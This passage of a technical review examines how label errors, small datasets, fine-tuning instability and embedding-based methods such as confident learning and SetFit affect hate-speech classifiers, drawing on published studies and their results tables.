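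Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, and random errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. The rule of thumb roughly predicts the 20% result. It equates 2,818 labels with 20% errors to about 1,010 clean ones, and training on 987 clean labels lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, to 82.7%. The rule overestimated the harm at 40% errors. It equates those labels to about 110 clean ones, but the model still reached 78.2%, compared with 74.3% for 143 clean labels. One likely reason is that most of the questions had three or more possible answers, so the random errors were spread over several wrong classes. The smaller training sets also got fewer training steps, which may have lowered their accuracy.

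Patterned errors did about twice as much damage. When Khan and Misri relabelled 20% of the messages with the answer that models most often confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, to roughly the level reached with 564 clean labels. They ran each condition only once, and they used the test messages to find the confusable answers, which may exaggerate the difference slightly. Still, real errors may well resemble the patterned ones. When a second language model's answer differed from the label, it was the confusable one about half the time.

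### How large models memorise wrong labels

Angluin and Laird's result assumes that the learner chooses from a limited set of rules. BERT has so many weights that some setting of them will almost certainly reproduce every label in a set of 1,000 training posts, including the wrong ones. Minimising disagreement with the labels then no longer favours the correct rule, because the model can memorise the wrong labels.

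*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites a 2020 finding by Liu and colleagues that models learn mainly from correct labels in the early passes through the data and gradually memorise the wrong ones later. The correct labels come first because many correctly labelled posts share the same patterns, so one adjustment to the weights improves the predictions for all of them. Once the model has learned these patterns, the remaining loss comes mostly from the exceptions. If the model assigns a post's label a probability of 99%, the post adds 0.01 to the usual training loss. A mislabelled post with a label probability of 5% adds 3.0, or 300 times as much, so further training concentrates on the mislabelled posts.

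Stopping training early helps, but researchers usually decide when to stop by checking the score on a development set, which may contain the same errors. Stopping early can also prevent the model from learning from correctly labelled posts of a rare type, because these, like wrongly labelled posts, are exceptions to the common patterns.

Smaller classifiers can fit wrong labels too if there are few enough posts. Logistic regression on vectors of 768 numbers can reproduce almost any labels for up to 769 posts, unless training penalises large weights. Methods that train on pairs of posts can also repeat a single wrong label in many pairs.

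In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues reported that deep networks can tolerate very heavy label noise. This finding, often cited as reassurance, came from standard image collections with tens of thousands of training examples or more. By the rule of thumb, 60,000 labels with 40% random errors are worth about 2,400 clean ones, enough for a model to learn a good deal, but 500 labels with the same error rate are worth only about 20. A small dataset has too few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, and the model can memorise every label, including the wrong ones.

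### Fine-tuning on labels of different quality

*Improving hate speech detection with large language models* (Umansky, Kubli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test with harmful content. Five groups of people labelled the same 494 German comments from the websites of two Swiss newspapers, including comments that moderators had hidden or deleted. At least three people from each group labelled every comment, and the majority vote became the group's label. Three experts labelled the comments independently, then discussed the roughly 20% they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. By this standard, 238 comments (48%) were harmful, meaning hateful or otherwise toxic.

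Umansky and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 or 250 of the comments. Every group's version was trained on the same comments, so only the labels differed. The table gives the results for separating harmful comments from harmless ones. The F1 scores are for the harmful class and were calculated from the counts in the paper's supplement.

| Source of labels | Annotators | Alpha | F1, 100 comments | F1, 250 comments | Accuracy, 250 comments |
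|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 3 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 84% |
| Crowdworkers from Prolific | 53 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 79% |
| Citizen scientists | 24 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 77% |
| Activists from an NGO | 107 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Crowdworkers from Appen | 17 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 71% |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.79 and an accuracy of 76%. Only fine-tuning on the trained research assistants' labels raised F1 above that. With 250 comments, the model almost matched the assistants, whose majority labels had an F1 of 0.84 against the experts' consensus. Umansky and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps only if the annotators label better than the model already does.

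A model can inherit its annotators' pattern of errors. The activists' labels had the highest precision of any group but the lowest recall, because they left many harmful comments unflagged. The model trained on 100 of their labels missed 92 harmful comments, and the one trained on 250 missed 105. With the research assistants' labels, the same increase reduced the misses from 58 to 39. The Prolific crowdworkers made a more extreme error when the task separated hateful comments from toxic ones. They hardly used the "toxic" label, and the models trained on their labels didn't apply it to any of the 94 toxic comments.

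However, whether other groups' labels help depends on the baseline and the metric. The original model scored 0.79 with a different prompt. With the prompt used for fine-tuning, it scored only 0.54, and every group's labels improved on that. The weaker labels did therefore teach the model something, although a team that can choose its prompt should still compare fine-tuning with 0.79. Fine-tuning on the Prolific labels also reduced the number of harmless comments wrongly flagged from 106 to 38 out of 256, which raised accuracy from 76% to 79% even though F1 fell slightly. Flagging every comment would have given an F1 of 0.65, not far below the lowest scores in the table.

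The differences between groups may also be overstated. The counts for each model add up to all 494 comments, so the test apparently included the comments used for training. On up to half of the test, a model that had memorised its training labels would then score higher if those labels were accurate and lower if they were not.

### Finding wrong labels automatically

Confident learning is a method for finding likely errors without relabelling the whole dataset. Its standard implementation is a software library called Cleanlab. As Shevchenko and Bruches describe it, the method works like this:

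1. Split the training posts into several parts, for example four. Train a classifier on three of them and predict the fourth, then rotate until every post has probabilities from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, calculate the average probability that the classifiers gave that class among the posts with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Mark a post as suspect if its probability for a different class is above that class's threshold.
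4. Count the suspects for each combination of given label and likely true label. This table estimates how many errors of each kind the dataset contains.
5. Delete the suspects, or have someone check them, and train the final classifier on the result.

Suppose a classifier gives posts labelled harmless an average probability of 0.90 of being harmless. With that average as the threshold, a post labelled harmful is suspect if the classifier gives it a 0.93 probability of being harmless, but not if it gives 0.80. A separate threshold for each class is useful because classifiers are usually less confident about a rare class.

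In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara used the method in a 2026 competition on recognising reclaimed language in tweets about LGBTQ+ people. The training sets had only 769 English, 814 Italian and 657 Spanish tweets. Their system converted each tweet into a vector of 1,024 numbers, used logistic regression and Cleanlab to find tweets with suspect labels, deleted them, and trained a small neural network on the rest. It also used machine translation to create extra examples of the rare class.

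F1 for reclaimed language was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues did not report how many tweets the filter deleted or how the system performed without it, so we can't tell from these scores whether the filter helped. Automatic deletion is also risky for this task because a reclaimed slur looks much like a hostile one, so a simple classifier may reject a correct label with high confidence.

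Deleting correctly labelled but unusual examples is the main danger in small datasets. The classifiers used to find errors learn from the same few posts, so they can't distinguish a wrong label from a kind of post they have rarely seen. If Davidson and colleagues' dataset were split into four parts, each classifier would learn from only about 22 of the 30 or so hateful tweets about religion, and might confidently label the rest harmless. The thresholds would do little to prevent this, because they adjust for each class but not for rare types within it. Deleting those tweets would remove most of what the final classifier could learn about religious hate, but would barely change the results on a test set with half a dozen similar tweets.

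Shevchenko and Bruches measured the effect of deletion on three Russian datasets, none of them about harmful content. They compared it with the effect of deleting the same number of examples at random.

| Dataset | Training examples | Deleted | Macro F1 before | After confident learning | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 49,123 | 1,841 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Acceptable sentences | 8,524 | 1,567 | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
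| Logical inference | 2,337 | 829 | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |

In the dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, 1,289 of the 1,567 deletions came from the rarer "unacceptable" class, and macro F1 fell by almost 4 points. Dataset Cartography, which looks for examples whose labels a model fails to learn over repeated passes, took an even larger share of its deletions from that class (1,160 of 1,234). On the smallest dataset, confident learning deleted more than a third of the examples and still improved the score slightly, but the test set had only about 290 examples, so the gain amounts to roughly four more correct answers. Its much larger advantage over random deletion is better evidence that the examples it deleted had little value.

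Checking the flagged posts by hand avoids most of the danger. If the method flags 300 posts in a dataset of 2,000, an annotator who takes ten seconds per post can reread them in 50 minutes. The annotator should not see the classifier's prediction, and should get some unflagged posts mixed in, so that they don't change a label just because the post was flagged.

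## Fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred examples

Even if every label is right, a few hundred posts are very little data for a model with more than 100 million weights. Fine-tuning on them can still improve the model a lot, because it can already process language. But the posts don't fully determine how the model will treat new ones, so two models fine-tuned on the same posts can behave quite differently.

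### What training changes

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, including those of the new output layer. This layer starts from random values and is tiny, with 2,048 of the 340 million weights in the large version of BERT. For each batch of posts, training calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

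new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Typical settings are a learning rate of 0.00002, batches of 16 posts and three passes through the data. With 1,000 posts, that means 63 batches per pass and 189 updates in all. (Most software uses a refined version of this formula called Adam.)

Updating every weight in a model with billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so people often train an adapter instead. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 1,024 × 1,024, it contains about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* is 1,024 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 1,024, so training adjusts only 32,768 numbers. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

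*One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) used LoRA to train 0.16% of the about 14 billion weights in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. That is still more than 20 million weights, enough to memorise a few hundred labels. LoRA also doesn't seem to offer much protection against wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a classification task, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached 75.5% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA.

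Many settings of a model's weights can fit a small dataset equally well. Suppose a simplified classifier gives a post *a* points for containing a slur and *b* points for mentioning a minority group, and flags the post if the total is above 2. If every hateful post in a small training set contains both and every harmless post contains neither, the settings *a* = 4, *b* = 0 and *a* = 0, *b* = 4 both classify all the training posts correctly. But the first misses all hateful posts without slurs, and the second flags every news report that mentions the group. Adding one harmless post that mentions the group to the training set would rule out the second setting. A real model has millions of weights and only a few hundred posts to constrain them, so many settings remain possible. The one that training reaches depends on the pretrained weights, the random starting values of the new layer and the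 order of the posts.

### How scores rise with more posts

The most detailed learning curves for hate speech come from *Data-Efficient Strategies*, for which Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned 3,000 models in 2022. They trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian tweets, using 12 sample sizes: 10 to 50 posts in steps of 10, 100 to 500 in steps of 100, and then 1,000 and 2,000. For each size, they drew ten random samples and averaged the results. They tested a monolingual model for each language and XLM-T, a multilingual model pretrained partly on tweets. They fine-tuned XLM-T either on the target language alone or on 20,000 English posts from one of three datasets and then on the target language.

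The table gives the average macro F1 of the monolingual models on held-out posts from the same dataset. The third column shows the score of a classifier that never flags anything, calculated from the share of hateful posts.

| Language | Hateful posts | Never flagging | 20 posts | 50 | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
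| Portuguese | 31.5% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred posts. The Italian model gained 33 points between 20 and 200 posts, but only 6 more between 200 and 2,000. The Hindi model did no better with 50 posts than a classifier that never flags anything, and XLM-T without English training was still at that level with 300. Only 12.3% of posts are hateful, so a sample of 50 contains about six hateful posts and a sample of 300 about 37, which probably explains part of the slow start.

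Röttger and colleagues summarised each curve with a formula:

F1 = b0 + b1 × ln(N)

Here *N* is the number of training posts, and *b0* is the predicted score for a single post, since ln(1) is 0. For the monolingual Spanish model, *b0* is 0.288 and *b1* is 0.0792, and the formula explains 92% of the variation in scores. Doubling *N* always adds b1 × ln(2), which is 0.055 here, or 5.5 points, whether the dataset grows from 10 posts to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Across the five monolingual models, a doubling adds between 2 and 6 points. (The smallest gain evidently belongs to Hindi, although the published table lists it under Italian.)

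Each extra point therefore takes more labelled posts than the last. Raising the Spanish model's score by one point takes about 13% more posts, which is 27 for a team that has 200 and about 270 for a team that has 2,000. Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling a small set first, then checking how much each further batch improves the model.

The formula summarises the tested range reasonably well but predicts poorly beyond it. Its predicted score rises without limit, and for Spanish it reaches a perfect score at about 8,000 posts. The prediction is already too high at 2,000 posts, where the formula gives 0.89 and the model scored 0.84. The last doubling, from 1,000 posts to 2,000, added one point instead of the 5.5 the formula predicts.

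In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) used a formula with a ceiling, F1 = a − b × N^(−c), where *a* is the score the curve approaches as the number of labels, *N*, grows. They trained simple classifiers, without any pretrained model, on news topics in 16 languages and tweet sentiment in 12. With 400 labels, the classifiers reached on average 90% of their full-data score for topics but only 78% for sentiment, and in 11 of the 12 sentiment languages the curve was still rising at the full training size. Where a curve flattens depends on the task, so the bend near 200 posts in the hate speech curves is not a general rule.

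### Training on English first

English posts can partly replace posts in the target language. With 20 Italian posts, XLM-T scored 0.40 without earlier training on English and between 0.63 and 0.66 with it. In Portuguese, after training on one of the English datasets, XLM-T needed only 100 posts to match the score the monolingual model reached with 300.

This advantage had mostly disappeared by about 200 posts, and with 1,000 Portuguese posts all five kinds of model scored 0.71 or 0.72. With 2,000 posts, the monolingual models were often slightly ahead. Vangala and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added training data from other African languages. The extra data raised macro F1 for sentiment by 8 points with 25 target-language labels, made no difference on average with 800, and lowered the score with the full dataset in 8 of 12 languages.

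When target-language posts were scarce, Founta and colleagues' tweet dataset was the most useful English dataset on most of the held-out test sets. On Multilingual HateCheck, the best English dataset by far was a set of posts that people had written specifically to fool hate speech classifiers.

### Better on the test set, worse on HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues also tested every model on Multilingual HateCheck. The next table shows macro F1 for XLM-T after training first on the English posts written to fool classifiers and then on 20 or 2,000 posts in the target language.

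| Language | Held-out posts, N = 20 | Held-out posts, N = 2,000 | HateCheck, N = 20 | HateCheck, N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

In the first three languages, training on 100 times as many posts improved the held-out score but not the HateCheck score. In Hindi and Arabic, it made the HateCheck score much worse. The drop was even clearer for an Arabic model that had first trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets. With only ten Arabic posts, this model scored 0.51 on HateCheck. With 2,000, it scored 0.70 on held-out posts but 0.26 on HateCheck, close to the 0.23 that a model would score by never flagging anything.

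Röttger and colleagues attribute the decline to narrow datasets. The Hindi dataset came from searches for trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic dataset came from keywords related to hatred between Islamic sects. HateCheck covers seven target groups in each language. A model trained on more posts from a narrow collection may learn to recognise that collection's topics but lose some of the broader knowledge it got from English. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend collecting posts in several ways instead of labelling more from the same search.

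The poor results may also be due to the low share of hateful posts in the training data. The Hindi and Arabic datasets have the smallest shares, at 12.3% and 22.5%, whereas about 70% of HateCheck cases are hateful. The models that did badly flagged almost nothing. Training on mostly non-hateful posts may have led them to flag a post only on strong evidence, in which case a lower threshold would recover some of the loss. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the same datasets are both narrow and low in hateful posts.

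In *SEAHateCheck*, fine-tuning newer open language models on hate speech from social media improved precision for every model, but performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian.

### Different results from the same posts

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, including the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times across four standard language tasks, changing only the seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points on a task with about 2,500 training examples, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.3 points on a task with 67,000 examples. The starting values and the order of the examples contributed about equally to the variation.

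Some runs on small datasets failed completely, doing about as well as always choosing the most common class. Two studies traced many such failures to the training procedure. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT's developers had used a version of Adam that left out a correction. Adam scales each update using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, which the original method corrects for. Without the correction, the tenth update is about 6.5 times as large as it should be and the 189th is still 2.4 times as large. A run on 1,000 posts may end at about that point, whereas a run on a large dataset continues long after the error has faded. On the sentence task, 48% of the study's uncorrected runs had an accuracy below 55%, close to guessing.

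Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested whether small datasets cause fine-tuning runs to fail. They took 1,000 training examples from each of three larger datasets and fine-tuned the large version of BERT on each sample with 25 random seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than with the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as a full-data run, no runs failed on two of the datasets and one failed on the third, and the variation between seeds fell almost to its full-data level. Much of the instability therefore came from too few updates. Average performance was still lower than with the full datasets, because extra updates can't replace the information in the missing examples.

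Röttger and colleagues trained for five passes in batches of 16, so a model trained on 20 posts got only ten updates and one trained on 200 got 65. Some of the steep early rise in the learning curves above may therefore reflect longer training as well as more posts. With more passes, the smallest samples might have produced better models.

Longer training doesn't remove all the variation. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with almost the same training error could still differ noticeably on new examples, as one would expect if many settings of the weights fit the training data. Two models with equal accuracy can also disagree on individual examples. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, point out that two models could each score 50% by being right on different halves of the test set. They recommend measuring this disagreement as well as accuracy, for instance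 with Fleiss's kappa, which is also used to measure agreement between human annotators.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured how much the results of RoBERTa-large, which is about the same size as BERT-large, varied across five random seeds. On yes-or-no questions about a text, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions on average. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they differed on 21%. In moderation, a difference like this would mean that whether some people's posts stay up depends on the seed, even though the overall score looks stable.

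Evidence on how much the random seed affects larger models is mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated LoRA training with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained Llama-2 with 40% of the labels flipped, and the seed alone could determine whether the model still performed well or collapsed. *One Rate Is Not Enough* reports little variation, but over only three runs. None of the three papers tested small hate speech datasets.

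Zhang and colleagues recommend five to ten runs with different seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with five runs each has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing settings without flattering the result

Researchers usually fine-tune a model with several settings, such as different learning rates and stopping points, and keep the one that scores best on a development (or validation) set. If this set is small, the best score may be due to chance. Suppose ten settings all produce models with a true accuracy of 80%. On a development set of 50 posts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the best of the ten will score about 89% on average if their errors are independent. With 500 posts, it will score about 83%. Real models share many errors, which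 reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

Choosing the best of many random seeds can also overfit the validation set. Dodge and colleagues' best run on the sentence task scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model, but they picked it from 625 runs using only 277 validation examples. Zhang and colleagues found that after too many attempts, the score on separate test data started to fall even as the best validation score kept rising.

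A large development set makes the choice of settings more reliable, but it can make a method seem to need far fewer labels than it does. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes "tuned" few-shot learning, which uses many extra labelled examples to choose settings, from "true" few-shot learning, which uses only the few training examples. For ADAPET, a few-shot training method, choosing settings without the extra examples lowered performance by 2–10% on eight tasks. Perez, Kiela and Cho tested cross-validation as the alternative, in which a model trains on part of the small dataset and predicts the rest, in rotation. On average, it was only slightly better than picking settings at random.

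Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should compare a tuned method with ordinary training on all the labels the method used, including those in the development set. By this standard, Röttger and colleagues' models with 20 training posts used 520 labels in most languages, because the team used a development set of 500 posts to choose the best of the five training passes. Choosing among so few options probably didn't inflate the scores much, but a team with 520 labels would do better to train on most of them. The monolingual Italian model scored 0.76 with 500 training posts, compared with 0.40 with 20.

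A team without a large development set can choose the settings in advance, using values that have worked on similar tasks, and train long enough to avoid failed runs.

### Learning curves for current open models

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (October 2026) published learning curves for HateXplain's three classes in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They trained an adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights in 4 bits each. With 100 labelled posts, macro F1 rose from 0.44 to about 0.58, averaged over three seeds. DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller BERT-style model, was trained on all 15,330 posts, over 150 times as many, and scored 0.70, only about 12 points higher.

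To account for the earlier findings about instability, Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa for 20 passes through the data on samples of up to 500 posts, with at least 500 updates in every run. They used the same schedule for the adapters, and none of the runs failed. However, they used a large development set of 1,921 labelled posts to choose which version of each model to keep, so the result for 100 posts is tuned few-shot learning in Perez and colleagues' sense.

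In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) also found that larger models can learn more from a small dataset. They compared methods on 13 classification and scoring tasks, each with 500 training labels plus a validation set. For each task, they measured the gap in score between a model that used only a prompt and the method in the task's original paper. LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B closed 97% of this gap in the median task, compared with 59% for smaller models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The tasks came from many fields, so 97% is not an estimate for hate speech.

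Even a capable model can learn a dataset's unwritten rules from its labels. In a hate speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan examined, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. The prompted model applied the label according to its literal meaning and chose it for 85 test posts, whereas the annotators had chosen it for 150.

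Results for less widely used languages are more uneven. *AfriHate* (2025) tested SetFit, a few-shot training method, on hate speech in African languages. The average score rose from 35.5 without examples to 42.8 with five examples and 52.9 with 20. The score for Swahili rose from 35.3 to 74.7, but the score for Tigrinya fell from 47.3 to 39.0.

A curve can also flatten because of errors in the test labels. Eilertsen and colleagues considered many of HateXplain's test labels problematic, and a model that classified those posts correctly would lose points. A score near 0.70 may therefore partly reflect problems with the test labels.

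## Classifiers built on text embeddings

Unlike fine-tuning, training an embedding-based classifier needn't depend on the random seed, because the language model stays unchanged ("frozen") and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution.

### From a post to a boundary

An embedding model splits a post into words and parts of words and computes a vector for each, which also depends on the rest of the post. It then typically averages these into one vector for the whole post. Sentence Transformers, the models in most of the small-data studies below, have had extra training so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

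cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Logistic regression flags a post if w·x + b is above 0. The boundary, where w·x + b equals 0, is a straight line in two dimensions and the equivalent flat surface in 768. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the *k* training posts whose vectors are closest to the new post's and assigns the majority label among them. It has no weights to learn, so it counts every difference between posts, including topic and style, whereas logistic regression can ignore irrelevant differences by giving them weights near zero.

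### Why the penalty decides the result

Logistic regression has far less capacity to memorise its training posts than BERT does, but its 769 values are still a lot for 200 posts. Requiring a score of exactly +1 for every harmful post and −1 for every harmless one gives 200 equations with 769 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any set of labels, even random ones, unless some of the vectors are exact combinations of others. Classifying every training post correctly is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

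Infinitely many boundaries separate the 200 posts, and regularisation determines which one training produces. The usual method minimises the sum of the training losses plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ penalises large weights more.

In an invented example, each of 200 posts has a shared feature, which is +1 in harmful posts and −1 in harmless ones, and a private feature that no other post has. One post has the wrong label. With λ = 1, logistic regression (without the constant *b*) gives this post a 94% probability of belonging to its true class, because fitting the wrong label would require a large weight on a feature that only this post has. With λ = 0.01, the penalty on large weights is smaller, and the probability of the true class falls to 16%. Both versions classify the other 199 posts correctly.

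Another way to limit memorisation is to shorten the vectors. Logistic regression on 64 numbers can memorise arbitrary labels for only about 65 posts. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* compressed the vectors of six embedding models to 64 numbers by keeping only the directions in which they varied most. Boosted decision trees trained on the short vectors did almost as well as those trained on the full ones, and the best English result, 77.2% accuracy, came from compressed vectors. The datasets were large (even the Lithuanian one had 12,000 comments), but the compression doesn't use labels, so a team with 200 labelled posts could calculate the compression from thousands of unlabelled ones.

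### What the vectors may leave out

A classifier cannot learn a distinction that the embeddings have lost, however many labelled examples it is trained on. Embedding models trained for similarity tend to place an insult close to its rebuttal, because the two share a topic and most of their words. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), even "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get vectors with a high cosine similarity.

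Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested this with arguments instead of abuse. They gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it, then retrieved the arguments with the most similar vectors. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Fine-tuning on examples of both sides cut this to 2%, but on another test set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

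The drop to 2% required changing the model, so it doesn't show whether the original vectors had lost the distinction or gave it little weight. A small difference between two vectors can be enough for logistic regression to tell them apart. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 dimensions of BERT's vectors that responded strongly to negation. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tested whether the internal vectors of chat models reveal which of 30 personas the model has adopted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, nearest neighbours scored about 0.77 for a Llama model, and logistic regression scored 0.97 on the same vectors.

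Small differences between embeddings are hard to learn from a small dataset. To separate two posts by 4 in log-odds, a classifier needs a weight of 4 if their embeddings differ by 1 in the relevant direction, but a weight of 40 if they differ by only 0.1. The L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared weight, is then 100 times as large, so it takes many more examples for the improvement in fit to outweigh it.

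Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and Young (2020), in *Countering hate on social media*, trained regularised logistic regression on paragraph embeddings of tweets from two organised German groups, one posting hate and the other opposing it. Crowdworkers' judgements of thousands of tweets closely matched the classifier's. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to separate hate from counter-speech, though with millions of tweets the classifier may also have learned each group's habits and slogans.

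Embedding-based classifiers confuse quoting hate with expressing it, and so do other models. The zero-shot model in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) labelled as hateful every example of counter-speech that quoted or referred to hate speech. GPT-4 also made this mistake in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), more often when the post contained quotation marks.

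### Fine-tuning large embedding models

If frozen embeddings don't capture a distinction, researchers can fine-tune the embedding model as well. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues did this for implicit hate in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025). Implicit hate relies on sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs. They tested four embedding models with 560 million to 7 billion weights, using a small two-layer network on top to produce the label.

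The study reports macro F1 scores up to 1.10 points higher than earlier methods on the training dataset's own test set and up to 20.35 points higher on other datasets. Both figures come from fine-tuned embedding models, so they don't show that frozen vectors are enough, but the study also trained the two-layer network on frozen vectors. The table gives macro F1 after training on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a collection of tweets from US extremist groups. SBIC, DynaHate and ToxiGen are separate datasets.

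| | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method on each dataset | 80.6 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

Freezing NV-Embed, the largest of the four embedding models, lowered its score by only 1.4 points on the corpus's own test set but by 8.3 points on ToxiGen. Even frozen, it kept about 12 of the 20 points gained over earlier methods on ToxiGen. Model size can't explain the whole gain. The earlier methods used much smaller models such as BERT, but Qwen3-8B, a general language model slightly larger than NV-Embed, did worse on all four datasets even after fine-tuning. NV-Embed probably did better because it was trained to produce useful embeddings.

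The results were weaker after training on SBIC. Fine-tuned NV-Embed was 1.8 points behind the best earlier method on SBIC itself, and the frozen version beat the earlier methods only on ToxiGen. None of these training sets was small; the Implicit Hate Corpus, for example, had about 11,200 training tweets.

### SetFit's two stages

*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, a two-stage method for adapting an embedding model with far fewer labels.

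The first stage is contrastive tuning, which trains the embedding model on pairs of posts. A pair has a target of 1 if both posts have the same label and 0 if their labels differ. The model computes a vector for each post, and training adjusts the model's weights to bring the cosine similarity of the two vectors closer to the target. If the loss is squared error, two harmful posts with a similarity of 0.3 have a loss of (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, while a harmful and a harmless post with a similarity of 0.8 have a loss of 0.64. Training can therefore move the vectors for an insult and its rebuttal apart if the training set contains such examples.

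In the second stage, the tuned model stays fixed and converts each original post into a vector. A logistic regression classifier then learns from these vectors and the posts' labels.

SetFit's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was largest when labels were very scarce. With eight examples per class, it averaged 62.3 across five tasks, compared with 43.0 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model three times its size. With 64 examples per class, the lead shrank from 19.3 points to 5.6. *Few-shot learning for sentence pair classification and its applications in software engineering* (2023) largely reproduced the advantage.

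However, those tasks covered subjects like sentiment, emotions and spam, and harmful content may be harder to classify. In *How Far Can a Few Shots Take?*, Salmela (2025) tested SetFit on Finnish texts, including toxic comments, with 8 to 64 examples per label. SetFit did not match the best published results, and in some cases 16 or 32 examples per label seemed to provide most of the benefit.

### How one wrong label spreads through the pairs

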